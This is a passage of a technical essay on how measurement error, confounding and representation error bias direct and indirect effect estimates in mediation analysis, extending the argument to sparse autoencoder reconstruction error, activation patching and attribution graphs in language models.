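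A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the share of exposed people who truly have the mediator, $p^*$ the share recorded as having it, and $J$ the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. Misclassification multiplies the exposure's effect on the mediator by $J$. Among exposed people, it multiplies the difference in outcome between the two mediator categories by $Jp(1-p)/[p^*(1-p^*)]$. The indirect effect is the product of these two steps, so

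$$NIE^* = \frac{J^2\,p(1-p)}{p^*(1-p^*)}\,NIE.$$

The fraction plays the same role as λ. It is the squared correlation between the true and recorded mediator among exposed people, so it never exceeds 1. When sensitivity and specificity are both 70% and prevalence is 50%, it equals 0.16, which explains the heavy losses that Blakely and colleagues found. Interaction does not change the direction of the bias, because the calculation uses only the mediator's effect in exposed people.

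Covariates can change the usual direction of bias. The formula applies separately to each group of people with the same covariates, and the fraction of the indirect effect that the estimate recovers can differ between groups. Suppose the indirect effect is 0.3 in one half of a population and −0.2 in the other, for an average of 0.05. If the fraction is 0.8 in the first half and 0.3 in the second, the estimates are 0.24 and −0.06, for an average of 0.09. The estimated average is nearly twice the true average, even though the estimate in each half is too close to zero.

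A similar condition applies to misclassified confounders. Adjusting for the recorded confounder gives an estimate between the unadjusted and true effects if the confounder moves the outcome in the same direction in exposed and unexposed people. This is relevant to mediation because averaging the direct effect over the mediator's distribution in the whole population is the same calculation, with the mediator in place of the confounder. Ogburn and VanderWeele argued that the condition is likely to hold in most of epidemiology, but also gave an exception, which *On the bias of adjusting for a non-differentially mismeasured discrete confounder* recounts. Thiazide, a drug for high blood pressure, lowers the risk of hypertension in the general population, but it also raises blood glucose, which may increase that risk in people with type 2 diabetes. *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured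 Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2020) shows that analysts can test the condition using only the recorded confounder when exposure and confounder are both binary.

When a mediator has three or more categories, even nondifferential error can inflate the indirect effect. Suppose harm from smoking is 0 for nonsmokers, 1 for light smokers and 2 for heavy smokers. Among unexposed people, 50% are nonsmokers, 20% are light smokers and 30% are heavy smokers. The exposure leads some nonsmokers to start and some heavy smokers to cut down, so the shares among exposed people are 30%, 50% and 20%, respectively. Average harm rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the indirect effect is 0.1.

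A survey that records only whether people smoke would miss the heavy smokers who cut down. It would show smoking rising from 50% to 70%, with an average harm of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, among exposed smokers. The estimated indirect effect would be 0.2 × 1.29, or about 0.26. The result would be the same if the survey had all three categories but assigned smokers to "light" or "heavy" at random. If the exposure had moved more heavy smokers into the light category, the true indirect effect could have been negative while the estimate remained positive.

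A binary outcome causes a different problem. In logistic regression, noise in the mediator not only shifts part of its effect to the exposure but also shrinks both slopes toward zero. Valeri's approximation for the slope on the exposure, without interaction, is

$$\theta_1^* \approx \frac{\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2\beta_1}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{1 + \theta_2^2\lambda\sigma_u^2/S^2},$$

with $S$ about 1.7. If the direct effect is large and the exposure barely affects the mediator, the shrinkage can outweigh the shift. For example, take $\theta_1 = 2$, $\theta_2 = 1.5$ and $\beta_1 = 0.1$, with true variance and noise variance both equal to 1. The estimated direct effect is then about 1.76 instead of 2, and the indirect effect is about 0.06 instead of 0.15, so both are too small. This problem largely disappears when the outcome is rare, because logistic regression then behaves like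 a model with a logarithmic link, for which Valeri finds the same bias as in the linear case.

### Error that depends on the exposure or the outcome

Error that depends on the exposure can create an indirect effect where none exists. Suppose that therapy teaches patients to notice and describe the support they get, so that they score $\delta$ points higher on the questionnaire than untreated patients with the same true support. The estimated indirect effect becomes

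$$\lambda\theta_2(\beta_1 + \delta).$$

In the original example with λ = 0.7, a reporting shift of half a point raises the estimated indirect effect from 0.42 to 0.63, slightly above the true 0.60, and a shift of one point raises it to 0.84. If therapy did nothing for true support, a one-point shift would still produce an estimated indirect effect of 0.42. A one-point shift in the other direction would completely hide a real indirect effect. The total effect remains correct in each case.

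Error that depends on the outcome inflates the slope on the mediator instead. For example, patients who feel unusually well may also rate their support more generously. Suppose each point of well-being not explained by therapy or support adds half a point to the support score, and this unexplained well-being has the same within-group variance as true support. Suppose the score also contains pure noise with a quarter of that variance. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.73, whereas the same amount of error unrelated to the outcome would have reduced the estimate to 0.40.

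Such dependence is a particular risk when people report the mediator after they know the outcome, as participants in case-control studies often do. It can also arise in medical records if doctors examine patients who later die more closely than those who survive. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, describes how Jackson and colleagues dealt with this in a study of antipsychotic drugs and mortality. Their mediators were medical events, and their methods for finding these events in the records gave few false positives but may have missed many cases. They assumed perfect specificity and varied the sensitivity from 0.25 to 0.75, separately for patients who survived and those who died. For some events, the corrected proportion mediated was higher than the original estimate and grew as the assumed sensitivity fell. Sensitivity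 appeared to matter more among survivors than among those who died.

Li and VanderWeele (2020), in *Direct Effects under Differential Misclassification in Outcomes, Exposures, and Mediators*, consider errors in all three variables. No simple rule covers the results, and Hochstedler Webb and Wells call the bias in direct effects from differential misclassification non-intuitive. Measures of a neural network's internal concepts can also have differential error, for example if a feature fails to activate on one kind of input.

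### Omitted confounders

Confounding between the mediator and the outcome often biases estimates in the opposite direction from noise. *When Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Fritz, MacKinnon and Kenny, 2014) examines the two biases together in a model with a single mediator. Psychologists usually worry about confounders that raise both the mediator and the outcome, such as an outgoing personality in the therapy trial. Omitting such a confounder makes the mediator's effect look too large.

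If the confounder is unrelated to the exposure, the two biases combine simply. Let $b$ be the amount that confounding would add to the mediator's slope if the analyst measured the mediator perfectly. The slope with a noisy mediator is

$$\theta_2^* = \lambda(\theta_2 + b).$$

The biases cancel when $b = \theta_2(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. In the therapy trial with λ = 0.7, this happens at $b \approx 0.26$, and the analyst gets the correct indirect effect of 0.60 by luck. The estimate is too low with less confounding and too high with more.

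When the biases cancel in this way, better measurement makes the estimate less accurate. A questionnaire with λ = 0.9 would give an indirect effect of 0.77, and a perfect one would give 0.86. A statistical correction for measurement error would also give 0.86 if the analyst did nothing about the confounder. The same happens when the biases only partly cancel, unless the original estimate was far enough below the truth that the correction brings it closer.

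Confounding can also bias the estimate in the same direction as noise, as it probably did in VanderWeele's antidepressant example. If $b$ were −0.3 in the therapy trial, the estimated indirect effect would fall to 0.21. At −0.8, it would fall to −0.14, and support would appear to harm patients.

Measuring the confounder may not solve the problem, since the measure can also be noisy. Hayes and colleagues point out that random error in covariates causes bias even when the exposure is measured without error. Adjusting for a noisy measure of personality removes only part of the confounding, and the rest still contributes to $b$.

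### Error in several variables at once

A noisily measured exposure can make a variable that has no effect on the outcome look like a mediator. Geneticists face this problem when they ask whether the activity of a nearby gene mediates the effect of a DNA variant on a trait. If the variant affects the gene and the trait separately, the gene's activity and the trait correlate only because both depend on the variant, and adjusting for the variant should remove the correlation. But if the recorded variant is an imperfect proxy for the causal variant, adjusting for it removes only part of the correlation.

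Suppose that the true variant correlates at 0.8 with both the gene's activity and the trait, which therefore correlate with each other at 0.64. If the recorded variant correlates at 0.8 with the true one, its correlations with the gene's activity and the trait are also 0.64. The usual regression formula then gives the supposed mediator a slope of

$$\frac{0.64 - 0.64 \times 0.64}{1 - 0.64^2} = 0.39.$$

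The estimated indirect effect is 0.64 × 0.39 = 0.25, or 39% of the total effect. The true indirect effect is zero, so the estimate is too high even though the analyst measured the supposed mediator perfectly.

Gastonguay and colleagues tested this case with a second batch of 100,000 simulated data sets, adding noise to all three variables as they had for full mediation. With 200 observations per data set, their method correctly found that the supposed mediator had no effect on the outcome in only 41% of data sets. It selected partial mediation in 39% and full mediation in 9%. As in the earlier simulations, it selected partial mediation more often when samples were larger.

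The problem remained when Gastonguay and colleagues removed partial mediation from the options and allowed only three structures. The method was right 62% of the time and chose full mediation 19% of the time. With these options, the method always rules out a direct link between the two variables with the weakest measured correlation, so it chooses full mediation when those two are the recorded exposure and outcome. In this simulation, that happens when the measured gene activity tracks the true variant more closely than either the recorded variant or the measured trait does.

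An analysis with several mediators can also attribute one mediator's effect to another. Suppose that the exposure raises two mediators by one unit each, and that each unit of the first raises the outcome by one unit while the second has no effect on it. Within exposure groups, both mediators have a variance of 1 and they correlate at 0.6. If the analyst measures the first with a noise variance of 0.5 and the second perfectly, the estimated indirect effects are 0.56 through the first and 0.26 through the second, and the estimated direct effect is 0.18. Most of the effect missing from the first mediator's estimate is attributed to the second. Cole and Preacher warn that such problems become more serious and harder to solve as models become more complex.

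### A checklist for the direction of bias

Before treating an estimated indirect effect as a lower limit, or an estimated direct effect as an upper limit, an analyst can ask:

- Does the mediator's effect differ between exposed and unexposed people? If so, the regression needs the products of exposure and covariates as well as the product of exposure and mediator.
- Could the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs? If so, the direct effect may be stronger than it looks, and a direct estimate near zero may hide a real effect.
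- Are the mediator and outcome continuous or categorical? A mediator with three or more categories has no guaranteed direction of bias, and logistic regression can understate both effects.
- Could the error depend on the exposure or the outcome? It helps to know who recorded the mediator, when they did so, and whether they knew the person's exposure or outcome.
- What else affects both the mediator and the outcome, and how well did the analyst measure it? The same question applies to the exposure if nobody assigned it, because error there can produce an indirect effect from nothing.

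## Deciding whether reconstruction error behaves like measurement error

The formulas so far apply when each person has one noisy measurement and the analyst estimates effects by regression. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is a vector with known values, and interpretability researchers usually intervene on the network instead of fitting a regression. Comparing the two problems therefore requires a formula that does not assume the error is random noise.

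### A formula for any kind of error

Write the true mediator as $M = M^* + U$, where $M^*$ is the recorded value and $U$ is whatever the record leaves out. Under classical error, $U$ is the noise with its sign reversed. Regressing $U$ on the exposure and the recorded mediator gives

$$U = c + aA + bM^* + r,$$

where $r$ is the part of $U$ that neither predicts. The coefficient $a$ is the average difference in the missing part between exposed and unexposed people with the same recorded value. The coefficient $b$ is how much the missing part grows with each unit of the recorded value. Substituting $M^* + U$ for $M$ in the outcome equation, without covariates or interaction, gives a measured direct effect of

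$$\theta_1^* = \theta_1 + \theta_2 a$$

and a slope on the recorded mediator of

$$\theta_2^* = \theta_2(1+b),$$

provided that the record does not depend on the outcome.

The indirect effect also requires the exposure's effect on the record, $\beta_1^*$. Because $M = M^* + U$, the exposure's effect on the true mediator is $\beta_1 = (1+b)\beta_1^* + a$. The estimated indirect effect is therefore

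$$\beta_1^*\theta_2(1+b) = \beta_1\theta_2 - \theta_2 a.$$

The direct effect gains $\theta_2 a$ and the indirect effect loses the same amount, while $b$ cancels out. In a regression, error assigns part of an effect to the wrong path only if the missing part still varies with the exposure among people with the same recorded value.

The therapy trial illustrates several cases. Therapy raises support by 1 point, and each point of support raises well-being by 0.6 points, so the true indirect effect is 0.60.

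| How the analyst records support | $a$ | $b$ | Estimated indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical error with λ = 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.42 |
| The same, plus half a point of over-reporting by treated patients | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.63 |
| Every score is half the true value | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Average for the patient's clinic and treatment group | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average for the patient's clinic, ignoring treatment | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

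The last two rows are examples of Berkson error, in which the true value equals the recorded value plus a remainder unrelated to the recorded value. According to *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, it arises when researchers assign everyone in a group the same value, usually the group's average. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that gave people with missing readings the average for their area. If the averages are exact and people vary equally within each area, using these averages does not bias the slope in a simple regression.

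Mediation analysis also requires the remainder to be unrelated to the treatment. Suppose that clinics differ in how much support their patients have, and that each clinic randomly assigns half of its patients to therapy. If the analyst records a separate average for each treatment group, the remainder is ordinary variation between patients, unrelated to therapy, and the estimated split between direct and indirect effects is correct. If the analyst records one average per clinic, treated patients have on average 1 point more support than untreated patients with the same recorded value. The remainder is still unrelated to the record, but it contains therapy's entire effect on support, so the whole effect of therapy on the outcome looks direct.

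The formula extends to vector mediators, such as activations. The coefficients $\theta_2$ and $a$ become vectors, and the misallocated amount is their dot product. The counterpart of $b$ no longer cancels entry by entry, so credit can move from one part of the record to another, as it did between the two correlated mediators in the previous section. A dictionary may contain many thousands of features.

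### The kind of error a dictionary makes

For a dictionary, the formula depends on whether the reconstruction error still changes with the exposure when the features are held fixed. Training offers some reassurance about $b$ but none about $a$. If the error tended to point along a feature's direction whenever the feature was active, training could reduce the squared error by increasing that feature's contribution. A dictionary trained on squared error alone should therefore have an error that is nearly uncorrelated with its features across the training text, which resembles Berkson error.

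The exposure plays no part in training, because the analyst chooses it later. If a dictionary has no feature for plural nouns, changing "teacher" to "teachers" may alter the error while leaving the features almost unchanged. The features then have the same limitation as the analyst's record of one average per clinic.

Many dictionaries do not have an uncorrelated error. They are often trained with an L1 penalty, which keeps few features active by adding the sum of the feature strengths to the training loss. With this penalty, the dictionary reaches a lower loss by recording every active feature as weaker than it is. If the best-fitting strength is 1.0 and the dictionary records 0.8, the remaining 0.2 stays in the error, in the same direction as the feature. The error then rises with the reconstruction, so $b$ is positive, whereas under classical error it is negative.

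Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in a small artificial model with eight-dimensional activations. Bal kept each dictionary's choice of active features and refitted only their strengths. In an L1 dictionary, the strengths rose by 22.5%, which closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap. In a TopK dictionary, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and has no penalty, the strengths changed by 0.05%.

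Shrinking a feature by a constant factor would not change how a regression divides an effect between direct and indirect paths, just as it would not matter if all smokers reported half of their cigarettes. Shrinkage matters in patching, because part of each feature's change stays in the reconstruction error. An L1 penalty can also set a weak feature to zero, and an exposure that raises such a feature slightly then changes only the reconstruction error.

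A dictionary's error, unlike a questionnaire's noise, is the same every time the same activation occurs. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that an activation is a sum of more true features than it has dimensions, and work out what an optimal dictionary would recover. In one example, three features share two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is present, at strength 0.7, the dictionary recovers it exactly. If the other two are also present, at 0.5 and 0.3, the dictionary returns 0.3 for the first and zero for the others, and a quarter of the activation's squared length goes into the error. An exposure that switches on the second and third features therefore changes both the error and the reading of the first feature, even though the first feature itself is unchanged.

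Features can also be wrong when there is no reconstruction error. In another of Cui and colleagues' examples, two features point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose the first has a strength of 1.0 and the exposure switches on the second at 0.8. The activation along their shared axis then falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The dictionary reconstructs this activation perfectly but represents the change as a weakening of the first feature, so the whole effect is attributed to the wrong feature. The activation would be the same if the first feature had really weakened, so the effect on later layers would be the same too.

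Bal found related failures in dictionaries trained on the artificial model. In a well-trained dictionary, 22 true features had a close match among the learned directions, but for two of them the matching direction never became active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained dictionary, this happened for 17 of 22. If the exposure acts through such a feature, that part of its effect has to appear in the reconstruction error or under other features. Cui and colleagues prove that an optimal dictionary avoids these problems when true features are so rare that two almost never occur together.

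### Why patching is different from regression

A patient's questionnaire score does not affect their well-being, so *LaMe* (2026), a statistical framework for hidden mediators, treats the recorded variables as consequences of the mediator rather than steps on the path from exposure to outcome. An analyst has to infer the mediator's slope from how scores and outcomes vary together, whereas patching does not involve estimating a slope.

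Noise therefore does not attenuate the average effect in patching. Suppose a network has a one-dimensional mediator with the same numbers as the therapy trial, and a reading of that mediator has λ = 0.5. A regression on the reading would give an indirect effect of 0.30. Patching in the recorded change would move the mediator by 1 point plus some random amount on each pair of inputs. If the output is linear in the mediator, the average effect over many pairs would be the correct value, 0.60, and the noise would only scatter the results for individual pairs.

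Patching goes wrong when the dictionary's features miss part of the activation's change. Suppose switching from one input to a contrasting one changes a two-dimensional activation by $(10, 1)$, and the dictionary recovers the first coordinate exactly but misses the second. The change has a squared length of $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$, and the dictionary misses only 1 of that, or about 1%, which is an excellent reconstruction by the usual standard.

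The effect on the output depends on the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit of each coordinate. If the gradient is $(0.1, 2)$, the total effect is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 2 \times 1 = 3.$$

The features account for 1 unit of this effect and the error accounts for 2, so the dictionary has missed two thirds of the effect. Other gradients give very different fractions for the same dictionary and change.

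| Output gradient | Total effect | Carried by the features | Carried by the error | Features' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 33% |
| (0.1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| (0.1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 200% |
| (0.1, −1) | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | undefined |

In the third row, the error's effect opposes that of the features, so the features appear to carry 200% of the overall effect. In the last row, the two effects cancel, so an analyst looking only at the features would see a sizeable mechanism behind a change that has no overall effect. Including the error in the circuit diagram as a separate node, called an error node, would make the cancellation visible.

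Regression and patching can give different results for the same dictionary, because a regression slope includes the effects of everything that moves along with the feature, while patching measures only what the feature's own direction does to the output. Suppose the gradient is $(0.1, 2)$ and the second coordinate is always a tenth of the first. Regressing the output on the exposure and the first coordinate over many inputs would give a slope of $0.1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.3$ on that coordinate. The indirect effect would be $10 \times 0.3 = 3$, the whole effect. Here $a$ is zero, because inputs with the same first coordinate also have the same second one. Patching the feature would still give 1.

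If the second coordinate instead varies independently of the first among inputs with the same exposure, the regression also gives 1 and counts the remaining 2 as a direct effect. In general, regression misallocates only the part of the error's change that the features do not predict, whereas patching the features leaves out the entire change. If the later layers are linear, a reconstruction error that behaves like exposure-independent Berkson error does not bias the average in either method. But the error does not average out when a researcher studies a single pair of prompts, so even this kind of error can misallocate much of the effect.

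These calculations treat the network's later layers as linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that the effects of separate features add up exactly if the rest of the computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the activations in question. To find out how far real models depart from this, they removed random subsets of the 16 strongest features on each prompt and measured how much of the variation in the output was not explained by the sum of the individual effects.

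The typical unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was about 2%. When Ma and colleagues instead added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its answers to exam questions, the unexplained share was 64%. Adding up separate contributions may therefore work reasonably well for removing active features but poorly for steering the model in new directions. The same caution applies to dividing an effect between the features and the error, because their contributions need not sum to the total.

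### When a representation drops a confounder

In the two-coordinate example, a small error hides a large effect. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, by Cong Cao, describes a similar problem, in which dropping a covariate with little variance can cause a large bias. Cao's representations summarise confounders in health records, not mediators in a neural network. The results are therefore evidence about reconstruction as a standard of quality, but we cannot use them to estimate how large the bias is in a language model.

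Cao considers a linear model in which the representation keeps every covariate except one, $R$, which is unrelated to the others and has variance $\sigma_R^2$. Let each unit of $R$ raise the exposure by $r_A$, the mediator by $r_M$ and the outcome by $r_Y$. Let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$ be the variances of the exposure and mediator that remain once their causes are known. Without $R$, the two steps of the indirect effect become

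$$\beta_1^* = \beta_1 + r_M\kappa, \qquad \theta_2^* = \theta_2 + \frac{r_Y r_M v}{r_M^2 v + \sigma_m^2},$$

where

$$\kappa = \frac{r_A\sigma_R^2}{r_A^2\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_A^2}, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma_R^2\sigma_A^2}{r_A^2\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_A^2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average rise in $R$ per unit of the exposure, and $v$ is the variance of $R$ among people with the same exposure. The bias in the total effect is $(r_Y + \theta_2 r_M)\kappa$. Randomising the exposure makes $r_A$ and $\kappa$ zero, which leaves only the bias in the second step.

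For example, suppose that $R$ has a variance of only 0.01 in the randomised therapy trial, that $\sigma_m^2$ is 1, and that each unit of $R$ raises both support and well-being by 10 points. The slope on support becomes $0.6 + 1/2 = 1.1$. The estimated indirect effect is then 1.1 instead of 0.6, and the estimated direct effect is −0.1 instead of 0.4, while the total is still 1.0. Two patients typically differ in $R$ by about a tenth of a unit, which has little effect on reconstruction but corresponds to one point of support.

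Cao proves as a corollary that, however small the variance of $R$, the bias can be made arbitrarily large by some choice of coefficients. No function of the reconstruction error can therefore bound the bias. The corollary does not imply that such coefficients are common.

The accompanying simulation used four hidden factors to generate 60 laboratory, diagnosis and survey variables, and added a rare diagnosis code that 10% of patients had. The code made treatment more likely, raised the mediator and lowered the outcome. Cao compressed each type of record with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a short numerical summary from which it can rebuild its input. Cao then adjusted for these summaries instead of the records and estimated interventional effects, which are versions of direct and indirect effects defined by shifting the mediator's distribution across a group instead of each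 person's own value. They suit settings where the exposure also affects a confounder of the mediator and outcome.

When the code was a moderately strong confounder, the 95% intervals for the indirect effect contained the true value in about 2% of 200 simulated data sets of 3,000 patients. With 1,000 patients, the figure was about 38% because the intervals were wider. The estimated indirect effect was too high by 0.186 and the estimated direct effect too low by 0.181, but the estimated total effect was off by 0.004. The simulation's settings imply a true indirect effect of roughly −0.7, so the estimate understated the effect's size by about a quarter.

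Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to which summaries to trust. The table shows results for 3,000 patients and summaries of different lengths. A lower loss means a better reconstruction.

| Numbers per type of record | Reconstruction loss | Bias when the code has no effect | Bias when the code is a moderate confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.00 | −0.107 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 25.19 | −0.056 | 0.132 |
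| 4 | 18.55 | −0.001 | 0.186 |
| 8 | 18.49 | 0.000 | 0.127 |

Better reconstruction went with less bias when the code had no effect. When the code had an effect, the shortest summary had the least bias despite having the worst reconstruction. This was because two of its errors partly cancelled, not because it was a better summary. Losing information about the hidden factors lowered the estimate by about 0.11, and losing the code raised it by about 0.19.

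Cao did detect the problem with another check, which tested whether adding the original records back to the models of the exposure, mediator and outcome improved their predictions. With 3,000 patients, the test flagged the four-number summary in every data set where the code was a moderate confounder and in none where it had no effect. Adding the code to the summary restored the intervals' coverage to 96.5%.

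*MediEncoder* (Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami, 2026) does use learned representations of the mediators. It treats a large set of biological measurements as noisy proxies for a few hidden factors and trains a network to summarise them. Given other conditions, its theory holds if the factors can be computed from the summary, even if the summary doesn't match them one by one. By the same reasoning, a dictionary might split or merge a model's true features and still give the correct indirect effect for a whole layer, provided it keeps all the information that later layers use. That would not be enough to attribute the effect to particular features.

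### How well reconstruction scores track behaviour

The two-coordinate example has a close counterpart in language models. In many of them, a few entries of the activation take extremely large values on certain tokens, often regardless of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these values in ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. Reconstruction scores weight each direction by its variance, so a dictionary can score very well by reconstructing that one direction accurately.

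In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The standard score, total variance explained, therefore understated the error in the rest of the activation about 890-fold. If the dominant direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the score understates the error in the rest by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$.

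Variance outside the dominant direction does not measure effect either. But if the enormous values are much the same on two similar prompts, most of the change the analyst wants to explain will lie outside that direction, where the reconstruction is worst. The problem also affects which features the analyst credits. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start.

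This matters much more for some published dictionaries than for others. Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share was typically about twice as high outside the dominant direction in Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. In Qwen Scope the ratio was about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded activations of extreme size, as the dictionary's developers had done in training. In the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the two shares were within about 5% of each other.

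The same amount of error can also have different consequences at different depths. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In Llama-3-8B, reconstructions in later layers harmed predictions less, partly because they were more accurate and partly because the remaining layers amplified the error less. Depth mattered much less in GPT-2 Small. Reconstruction scores are therefore hard to compare across layers or models.

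Two dictionaries with equal scores at the same layer may also preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives a two-dimensional case in which two reconstructions have the same squared error and the same number of active features, but each better preserves a different variable. Deshpande then trained pairs of dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, changing the training loss for one dictionary in each pair to protect whatever a linear regression could read from the activations. The altered dictionaries distorted these readings 10.6% to 11.4% less than the unaltered ones, with almost identical reconstruction error.

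That improvement applies to regressions that the analyst refits to the reconstruction, but the model's later layers are not refitted. On a task in which GPT-2 must choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence, the altered dictionaries did worse than the ordinary ones. Preserving information for an outside analyst is evidently a different goal from preserving it for the model's later layers, and minimizing squared error does not guarantee either.

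Vision models show a similar mismatch. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compares dictionaries for two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3. The dictionaries explained 89% to 94% of the variance in BiomedParse's activations but only 65% to 84% in DINOv3's. Yet the best sparse code for DINOv3 retained 93.0% of the original activations' performance at classifying anatomy, compared with 90.2% for BiomedParse. The comparison is between different models, so it provides little evidence about whether improving one dictionary's reconstruction would help.

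Ma and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with six dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. For each prompt, they compared the reconstruction error with how often the sum of individual feature effects predicted the wrong direction for the combined effect. Across 1,800 measurements for each of three behaviours, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to −0.01, so prompts with worse reconstructions had, if anything, slightly fewer wrong predictions. But they held the reconstruction error fixed while removing features, so their experiment doesn't show how much the error itself contributes to a behaviour.

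## Choosing how to treat the error term in a circuit

A dictionary splits an activation into features and a reconstruction error. An analyst tracing an effect through the model must then decide how to treat the error while everything else changes. Ma and colleagues kept it fixed when they removed features. Other researchers delete it, let it change in response to earlier layers like any other part of the model, or train a dictionary that leaves less of it. These choices assign the unexplained part of an effect to different places, as a very small network can show.

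### A network with two dictionaries

Suppose a network has an input $a$, which the exposure changes from 0 to 1. A first component computes two numbers from the input, and a second component computes two more from those:

$$p = 2a, \quad q = a, \qquad r = 2p + q, \quad s = p + q.$$

The output is $y = r + s + 2a$, where $2a$ comes from a path that skips both components. Each component's dictionary has one feature. Feature $f_1$ captures $p$ exactly and misses $q$, and feature $f_2$ captures $r$ exactly and misses $s$. The reconstruction errors are therefore $e_1 = q$ and $e_2 = s$.

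When $a$ is 0, every variable in the network is 0. When $a$ is 1, $p$ is 2, $q$ is 1, $r$ is 5, $s$ is 3 and the output is 10, so the total effect is 10. The network is linear, so this effect divides exactly among five routes.

| Route from input to output | Effect |
|---|---|
| Skips both components | 2 |
| Through $f_1$, then $f_2$ | 4 |
| Through $e_1$, then $f_2$ | 1 |
| Through $f_1$, then $e_2$ | 2 |
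| Through $e_1$, then $e_2$ | 1 |

Only 4 of the 10 units pass through features at both components. Another 4 pass through an error, and 3 of those also pass through a feature.

### Running the model on its reconstructions

The simplest treatment is to delete the error. At each component, the analyst computes the features, adds up their directions and passes only that sum to the rest of the model. In the small network, the second component then receives $p = 2$ and $q = 0$. It computes $r = 4$ and $s = 2$, but its dictionary passes on only $r$. The output is $4 + 2 = 6$.

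The analysis no longer includes the unexplained effect. The features now carry 4 of 6 units, or 67%, but that is a share of the effect in a different model. The total effect is now wrong, which the analyst can see by comparing the output with the original model's. With a noisy questionnaire, the total effect stays correct, so the analyst can't detect from the results that it has been misallocated.

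In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with reconstructions from cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With their largest dictionary, which had 10 million features, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

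That dictionary's average normalized reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but the errors compound across layers, which can explain the failure on half the prompts. Each layer's features are computed from activations that earlier reconstructions have already altered, and the dictionary was not trained on such activations.

### Holding the error constant

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a "local replacement model". They run the original model on the prompt and record the true output of every MLP. They then replace each MLP output with its reconstruction and add the difference between the two as a constant at each layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, and the denominators that the model uses to normalize its activations. On that prompt, every activation and output matches the original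 exactly.

With these quantities frozen, one feature affects the input of another linearly, and the analyst can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell\to t}\, g_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $g_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a change from layer $\ell$ to the target. Apart from constant terms, a feature's incoming edges add up to the input of its activation function.

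Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the small network's graph, the output receives 5 units from $f_2$, 3 from $e_2$ and 2 directly from the input. Feature $f_2$ receives 4 from $f_1$ and 1 from $e_1$. An analyst working backwards from the output can trace 4 of the 10 units only as far as error nodes, although all 10 came from the input.

The graph also understates the contribution of features upstream of an error. It shows $f_1$ contributing 4 units, but in the real network, changing $f_1$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 6, because 2 units travel through $s$. The graph understates the effect of removing the exposure as well. If $a$ goes back to 0 while the errors stay at 1 and 3, the output falls from 10 to 4, whereas the real output falls to 0.

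For some prompts, this cut leaves little to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, for malware in a prompt full of scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. They suspect that the dictionary did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who built *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the method, also warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

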